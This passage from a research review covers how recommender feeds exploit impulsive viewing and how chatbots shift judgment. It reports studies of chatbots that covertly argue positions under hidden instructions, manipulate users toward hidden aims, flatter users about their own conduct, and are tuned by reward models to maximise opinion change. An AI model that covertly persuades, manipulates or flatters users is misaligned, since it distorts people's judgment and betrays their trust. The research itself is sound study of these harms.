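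Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give an everyday example. A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms, like this host, treat every choice as a preference, and so can make users worse off even when they aim only to improve users' welfare.

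Their model divides the user in two. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item on the screen, while a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to visit at all and when to stop, if it gets the chance. Four quantities describe a visit:

- $v$ is what each video is worth to system 2, as long as it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the same time would be worth spent on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that system 2 is still interested in another.
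- $p$ is the chance that a video draws the user straight on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A visit therefore has a part that the user wants and a tail that she doesn't. The first part lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average and yields $v - W$ for each. The tail lasts $p/(1-p)$ videos on average and costs her $W$ for each, because she gets nothing from them and could have been doing something else. The expected number of videos $T$ and the expected value of the visit $S$ are

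$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose a video is worth 2 points to her, the alternative is worth 1, and her interest lasts for ten videos on average ($q = 0.9$). The platform then makes her want to watch more of its videos without making them any better.

| Chance that a video draws her on ($p$) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
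|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.9, her viewing almost doubles and the value she gets from a visit falls by 90 percent. If the videos are slightly more moreish, she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, viewing peaks at the level where a visit is worth nothing to her.

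The platform could also have reached 19 videos per visit by holding her interest for longer. If there were no moreishness and her interest lasted for 19 videos on average, the visit would be worth 19 points to her instead of 1. The average session length is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell which change it has made.

Moreish videos can sometimes be better for her. Suppose that raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raises the worth of a video from 2 to 2.2 points, perhaps because a gripping story is both harder to leave and more enjoyable. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to 11. If $p$ rises to 0.8 and the worth of a video to 2.32, the value drops to 9.2. The value of a visit therefore rises with viewing up to a point and then falls, and the viewing figures alone don't show where that point is.

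Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. In their model, $p$ is a property of the videos and doesn't depend on what the user has watched before. If sensitization occurs with media, it would raise $p$ for a particular person over months of use. She would move down the rows of the table even though the videos stayed the same and each was still worth 2 points to her. This induced preference shift would change what she wants at the moment of choice but not what she likes.

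The model also assumes that system 2's plans deserve more weight than system 1's impulses. But someone who planned to study for the evening and watched comedy instead may think the next day that the comedy was the better choice. Engineers who adopt the model have to make this judgment themselves, because viewing data can't show whether it is right.

### Users who try to correct the feed

People who notice that a feed has learned the wrong thing often try to retrain it by skipping videos they don't want to be tempted by. Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a NeurIPS paper. In the model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to maximize the total time she spends, and it infers what kind of user she is from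 what she opens.

Suppose a user gets 10 points from a documentary and 8 from a gossip clip, but a gossip clip holds her twice as long. Enough other users love gossip that the feed shows it by default. If she skips the first clip, she loses 8 points, and the feed learns that it should show her documentaries. Each later recommendation then gives her 10 points instead of 8. She needs four of these to recover her loss, so skipping pays only if she is looking at least five recommendations ahead. In general, writing $r_b$ for the reward from the item she values more and $r_a$ for the reward from the tempting one, her horizon has to exceed

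$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

If the gossip were worth 9 points to her, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead. A user who looks less far ahead opens every clip, so by the feed's measure it is serving her well. Shirali describes this user as having aligned herself with the algorithm.

A "not interested" button can make the task easier, even if she loses half a point by pressing it. The algorithm can use the press to identify what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to skip every gossip clip to show it. In Shirali's solution, she presses the button and still opens about half of the clips. She loses an average of 4 points by skipping and half a point by pressing, and the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25.

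In the model, the button helps only because the algorithm acts on it. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that people who press "Not interested" under a TikTok video about weight loss may keep getting videos on the subject. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the deliberate side always controls the decision to open one. A craving set off by a thumbnail could control that decision too, and the user would then lose her main way of correcting the feed.

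### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports the best measurement of how much more people use these apps than they plan to. For the experiment, which took place in 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

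To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In economics, habit formation means only that using something today increases demand for it later. People offered the bonus used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 39 percent less. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

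To test for problems of self-control, the researchers gave another random group an optional tool for setting daily time limits, which usually couldn't be overridden on the spot. In this group, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool, which they would have no reason to do if they always used their phones as they intended.

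Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. They assumed, conservatively, that the limits removed all of the self-control problem, which meant that the problem directly added 22 minutes of use a day. Those minutes also strengthen the habit, which increases use on later days. The model predicts that, in the long run, people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent less, if they had no self-control problems. More than half of that reduction therefore comes from how the model represents habit formation, including its assumptions about how quickly a habit fades.

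People seemed to understand their habits without acting on that knowledge. They correctly predicted how much the bonus for cutting down would reduce their use after it ended. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it started, and a person planning ahead would have begun to cut down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero.

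The effect varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The participants weren't representative of American adults, though reweighting them to match the population makes the estimated problem larger. The study included no adolescents and took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms.

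These figures measure a gap between plans and behavior, which isn't the same as wanting without liking, because a person may enjoy all 48 minutes and still wish they had gone to bed. The experiment also changed how much people used the apps but not the recommenders, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a different ranking would close.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking and wanting separately while people used a chatbot. They varied how strongly it behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. Its behavior ranged from formal and cold to friendly, with jokes, expressions of emotion, talk about itself and interest in the user.

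The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. The researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. They used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), +0.5 and +1. Simulated users found it much harder to talk the model out of a steered personality than out of one set by written instructions.

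In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five strengths, to emotional topics or political debates, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier sessions. About nine in ten stayed to the end. In a second trial, another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

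After every conversation, people rated on a 100-point scale how engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by about as much. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

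The researchers measured wanting mainly by separation distress. Each Friday, people rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were finished. Averaged over the month, those with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and rose faster the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was.

In a long friendship or marriage, excitement also fades while attachment deepens, and people don't usually consider that a disorder. Kirk and colleagues reply that in their trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as they grew more attached to it, and that their sense of being understood declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

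The researchers also estimated for each person whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe. But this figure covers all versions of the chatbot, including the cold ones, and counts anyone whose ratings moved in those directions, even slightly. The effect of relationship-seeking behavior was much smaller. Compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, relationship-seeking ones produced about 4 more cases per 100 people, or one for every 23. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.05, the usual threshold, in a two-sided test. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking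 chatbot and people who debated politics with a relationship-avoiding one, with one extra case for every 11 people.

Results on other measures were mixed. People who spent the month with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored about 6 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that didn't appear after a single session. At the end, everyone could leave or stay without extra pay to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent stayed. But people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to stay, on average, than people with relationship-avoiding ones.

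A month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and well-being into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking behavior on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate for social health was 0.04, which wasn't statistically significant. People felt a little better right after talking to a friendly chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

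People who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for four weeks had slightly worse emotional health afterward (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated politics with one. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had only one session. The political group had better emotional health than the single-session group, and the emotional group had about the same, which suggests that the emotional conversations more likely failed to help than did harm. But this comparison wasn't randomized, unlike those within each trial, and people who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people who agree to one session. The finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month has the same weakness.

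Separation distress is also a weak measure of wanting. It comes from a single question about a conscious feeling, whereas incentive salience can drive behavior that people don't notice in themselves. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their paid place in the study as well as the chatbot. The pay may explain part of the general rise, but it was the same for everyone, so it can't easily explain why distress rose faster with the friendlier versions. The researchers also fixed the schedule of chatbot use, so the trial couldn't show whether people who felt more wanting would have used the chatbot more often.

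To train chatbots, developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its greatest advantage. A rating after one session would have made that advantage look almost three times as large as it was a month later. Return visits might be no better as a training signal if they reflect wanting rather than liking.

People found the chatbot most appealing, and became most attached to it, at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5. They liked the strongest setting less. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that the typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a strength of about 0.28, and that models had been growing more relationship-seeking. Their chatbot was far less capable than today's leading systems, which may hold people's interest longer or respond more perceptively.

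### What regulators and courts have established about design

Officials in Europe and the United States have begun to treat compulsive use as a consequence of design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission thought infinite scrolling could push users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new content. TikTok called the findings false and promised to challenge them.

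The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* followed in November and concerned the recommender itself. The Commission accuses it of leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Officials told reporters they knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against an engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

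Neither finding is final, and neither establishes how many people use TikTok compulsively. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the November case depends on whether TikTok properly assessed the risks of its recommender and took reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can fail at both even if the risk later proves small.

In March 2026, the decision in the American case *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, as Allcott and colleagues report. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar allegations. The ruling settles legal responsibility but doesn't measure how much each feature adds to compulsive use, so an engineer deciding whether to remove autoplay or change the ranking would still need an experiment.

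### The case against the word "addiction"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in an economic sense, to mean habit formation combined with self-control problems. They defend this definition as precise and measurable, and economists have long applied it to smoking and drinking. It is also broad enough that watching late-night television or eating potato chips could meet it, even without craving, withdrawal or damage to anyone's life.

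Many of the participants wouldn't have called themselves addicted. About 42 percent didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. The bonus improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues estimated that overuse cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They and others have estimated that individual platforms give the same population between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value a year, so people can use something more than they would like and still be much better off for having it.

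Kirk and colleagues are also cautious about the comparison with drugs. Larger doses of an addictive substance usually deepen dependence, but their most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. They found no harm to health from relationship-seeking behavior, and they think it more likely that heavy use crowds out better activities. But their sample came from the general population, and they note that reports of mental health crises among users suggest a greater danger for vulnerable people.

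People cut their use by 39 percent for a bonus of $2.50 an hour, so they had some control over it. Some theorists take this kind of control in drug users as evidence that even heavy users are choosing and that the word "compulsive" is wrong for them. Robinson and Berridge agree that people with addictions respond to rewards and threats and can often resist. In their view, a compulsion can be an urge so strong that a person resists it many times and then gives in once, as a starving person might with food. On that account, the response to the bonus doesn't rule out addiction, because it doesn't measure how hard people had to work to cut back.

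Another reason to avoid the word "addiction" is practical. A company that screened its users for clinical addiction would miss the viewer in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who watches 19 videos and gets 1 point of value from them. She has no disorder, but she loses most of the value she could have gotten from the visit, and her viewing time makes her look like one of the feed's most satisfied users.

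## How conversation with AI changes considered judgments

People reflect using the facts, comparisons and arguments they have at hand, and many now get these from chatbots. A chatbot that supplies them can change someone's considered judgment without appealing to any impulse. This matters because considered judgment looks like the safest signal to train on. The viewer who gets only 1 point of value from 19 videos would probably say the next morning that she had wasted the evening, because by then the pull of the next video has faded and she can weigh the evening against what else she might have done.

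### Ways to change a verdict

Suppose a town plans to close a street to cars, and a resident is deciding whether she approves. She considers the air, the local shops and her drive to work. Write $b_i$ for the effect she expects on each of these and $w_i$ for how much she cares about it. Her overall judgment is

$$J = \sum_i w_i b_i.$$

She expects cleaner air (2 × 2 = 4), some harm to the shops (3 × −1 = −3) and a slower drive (1 × −2 = −2). The total is −1, so she is mildly against the plan. Then she uses a chatbot. The table shows five things the chatbot might do, each starting from this total.

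| What the chatbot does | What changes in her | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her all the evidence on shops, which on balance lose nothing | She expects an effect on shops of 0, not −1 | +2 |
| Shows her only the towns where trade grew | She expects an effect on shops of +1, not −1 | +5 |
| Describes the plan as a matter of children's health | Her weight on clean air rises from 2 to 3 | +1 |
| Suggests sentences about air and shops while she writes to the council | She never gets around to considering her drive | +1 |
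| Praises her for seeing through the council | She becomes surer of the view she already had | −1 |

The evidence about shops changes what she believes, while the appeal to children's health changes how she evaluates the same facts. One way to tell the two apart is to correct the facts afterward. If she has seen only the successful towns and someone then shows her the rest, her total should fall from +5 to +2. Correcting the facts about shops would not undo the greater weight she now puts on clean air. Surveys of how much people agree with a policy measure only the total, so researchers can't use them to tell which part of it changed.

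Not all of these influences are objectionable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. By that standard, a chatbot persuades the resident if it shows her all the evidence, but manipulates her if it hides its aim of getting the street closed and leaves out the failures, even if every fact it cites is true.

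### Persuasion by facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a conversation with AI can move people's political opinions. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers instructed 19 AI models, including some of the most advanced of early 2025, to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they talked for nine minutes on average.

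Some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the AI. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading its message did, which made conversation 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. That works out to a shift of about 7 points for the messages and 10 for the conversations. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points.

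Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than that plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, using details such as their politics or their reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average.

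These results suggest that the chatbots mostly changed what people believed about the issues rather than how much they cared about what was at stake. The evidence for this is indirect, because the surveys measured only agreement and the inference relies on which instructions worked.

Much of what people learned was true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an AI model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six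 or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones and start making false claims.

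Perfect accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side selects facts that support that side, so people could come away with only true beliefs and still be in the position of the resident who saw only the successful towns. Presenting 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation also means making one about every 25 seconds, which leaves people little time to consider what is missing.

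The experiments also show that developers can optimize for changed opinions as directly as for clicks. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. With this method, a small open model shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

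### Opinions and signatures

A company can check people's stated opinions against their actions only if the two usually change together. In that case, if people approved of a cause more after talking to a chatbot but did nothing more to support it, the company might suspect that only their answers had changed.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether conversations with AI lead people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about something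 neutral.

The persuasive conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They also made people's opinions of the petitions more favorable. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the later experiment.

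In the earlier experiment, the versions that people said they learned more from also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they didn't gain more signatures. In the later one, the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised them the most, by 23.7 points.

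These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that the people who signed had kept their old opinions. They also rest on few data points. With 15 versions, the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. The eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

An exploratory analysis of who responded gives better evidence that opinions and actions change in different ways. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already did. For example, someone who has favored disarmament for years can act on that judgment by signing after a short chat, without changing her mind.

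A system's effect on what people do is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on what they think, or vice versa. Signatures, clicks or purchases may rise without a change in opinion, or stay flat despite one, so a company that wants to know about both effects has to measure both.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a particular issue with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people use for ordinary purposes.

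They built their own chatbot platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It could add one or two sentences to a conversation that already touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation.
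- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** These people used the unmodified chatbot.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These people also used the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into many everyday conversations. They therefore expected persuasion to be easier.

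| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion toward the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, toward the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about UBI in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

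The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-percentage-point change in support was not statistically significant.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned universal basic income. The chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

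Low exposure explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between the covert and overt effects. Assignment to the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who heard an argument, which is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark is presumably much easier to ignore than a conversation devoted to the subject.

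The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks. The influence may have faded between mentions. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, but this comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign who had one.

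The chatbot could change people's opinions when they discussed the subject with it. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly made it favorable to social media for some of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a later analysis, the researchers took 437 messages that had received a covertly persuasive reply and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies higher, so training on approval would probably discourage a chatbot from openly trying to persuade users about policy.

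In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to X's algorithmic feed changed political opinions about three and a half times as much as the covert chatbot did, over a similar period. The two studies measured different opinions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that a feed can show people political posts whenever they scroll, while a discreet chatbot can bring up politics only when it fits the conversation.

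The UBI experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion on a policy much by quietly adding a restrained instruction to its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company trained the model to persuade or gave it slanted sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

The experiment tells us even less about values and personal decisions. People rarely bring up politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But someone wondering whether to end a relationship raises the subject herself, describes it at length and asks for an opinion. The chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence her, and it doesn't need a hidden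 instruction to do so if it already tends to agree with its users.

### Flattery about one's own conduct

Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. Members had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. These tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

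Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) then tested how such approval affects people. They first reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In the experiment closest to everyday use, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others.

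Afterward, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

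Even so, people preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Training on ratings like these can make a model more sycophantic, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

Unlike the chatbots that argued about politics, this one could offer few new facts, because its only information about the quarrel came from the user. It still changed how people judged their own conduct, perhaps partly because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user could therefore reach a sincere judgment without considering something that would have changed it.

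Participants often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. The conversation probably felt to them like the kind of reflection that is supposed to make a judgment trustworthy. If a company had asked them afterward whether they endorsed the advice on reflection, the flattering version would probably have scored higher.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. They didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the one-point difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to blame themselves. In the written dilemmas, Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so criticism moved people toward that consensus. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only one side of the story and couldn't tell which chatbot was closer to the truth. They measured intentions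 right after a single conversation and didn't check later who had apologized.

### Suggestions taken up while writing

A writing assistant can influence a judgment while the writer is still forming it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue for one answer. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions expressed in the posts, and a survey afterward showed that it had also shifted the writers' own views.

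Two later experiments with 2,582 people covered more contentious subjects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote among them. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, states that people's attitudes, surveyed after the task, had moved toward the AI's position. The shift occurred even in people who used none of the suggested text, Scientific American reports, so it doesn't depend on people defending suggestions they accepted.

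Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. A GPT-3-based assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Writers who might have used the pause to think of their next point instead read the suggestion, decided whether to accept it, and often went on to develop its idea. Writers were much more likely to cover a topic in their final essay if they had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly.

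The writers felt fully in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but the assistant had influenced which ideas they considered. The resident writing to her council could likewise reject every suggestion she disagreed with and still never think about her drive to work.

This makes it harder to collect considered judgments, because asking people to write out their reasons is a natural way to make them reflect. If they write with an assistant, some of the reasons will come from the assistant. The researchers designed the assistants in these experiments to take sides, so how much this matters in practice depends on how slanted ordinary writing tools are.

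### Whether disclosure protects people

Telling people that advice comes from an AI seems to do little to reduce its influence on their judgments. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but flattery affected their judgments about as much either way. General warnings did no better in the later co-writing experiments. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", even though they had warned people about the AI's bias both before and after the task.

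Specific warnings during the conversation worked much better in an experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim. When someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them toward risky decisions. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface marked manipulative replies for them, and they could click to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People who got these warnings moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the belief that the chatbot was promoting, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points for people who didn't.

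The warnings depended on information that no real user would have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use and which hidden aim to pursue, and the interface took its labels from that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate people wouldn't publish its chatbot's plans. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them about as often as it would by chance.

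Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also turn people against good advice. That is a concern because people who saw the warnings rated the chatbot lower on everything, including how capable it was. Still, in about 40 percent of their messages, they carried on with the conversation without resisting. When they did push back, they disputed the chatbot's arguments about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

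Velez and colleagues suggest a different safeguard against covert political persuasion. Since a chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, outside auditors could send it the same questions over time and check whether its answers change. Sycophancy may involve no sudden change for these audits to detect and no hidden aim for a warning to reveal. Auditors can still detect it by comparing a model's verdicts on personal quarrels with those of people who have no stake in them, as Cheng and colleagues did. Someone asking about her own quarrel usually can't make this comparison because she sees only the chatbot's verdict.

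## Estimating a shift before a system is deployed

Auditors can compare a chatbot's verdicts with other people's only after a developer has built the chatbot. A company choosing between two new recommenders would like to know, before anyone uses either, how each would change its users' tastes. This is difficult because the company has no data on how people respond to a recommender that has never run, and its records from past recommenders show what people chose but not what they preferred.

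In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to make the prediction anyway. Earlier researchers had written their own rules for how tastes change and simulated the consequences. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn those rules from past behavior. They still had to assume how a person with given preferences chooses from a set of options, but this is a much smaller assumption than assuming how those preferences change.

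### From past choices to future tastes

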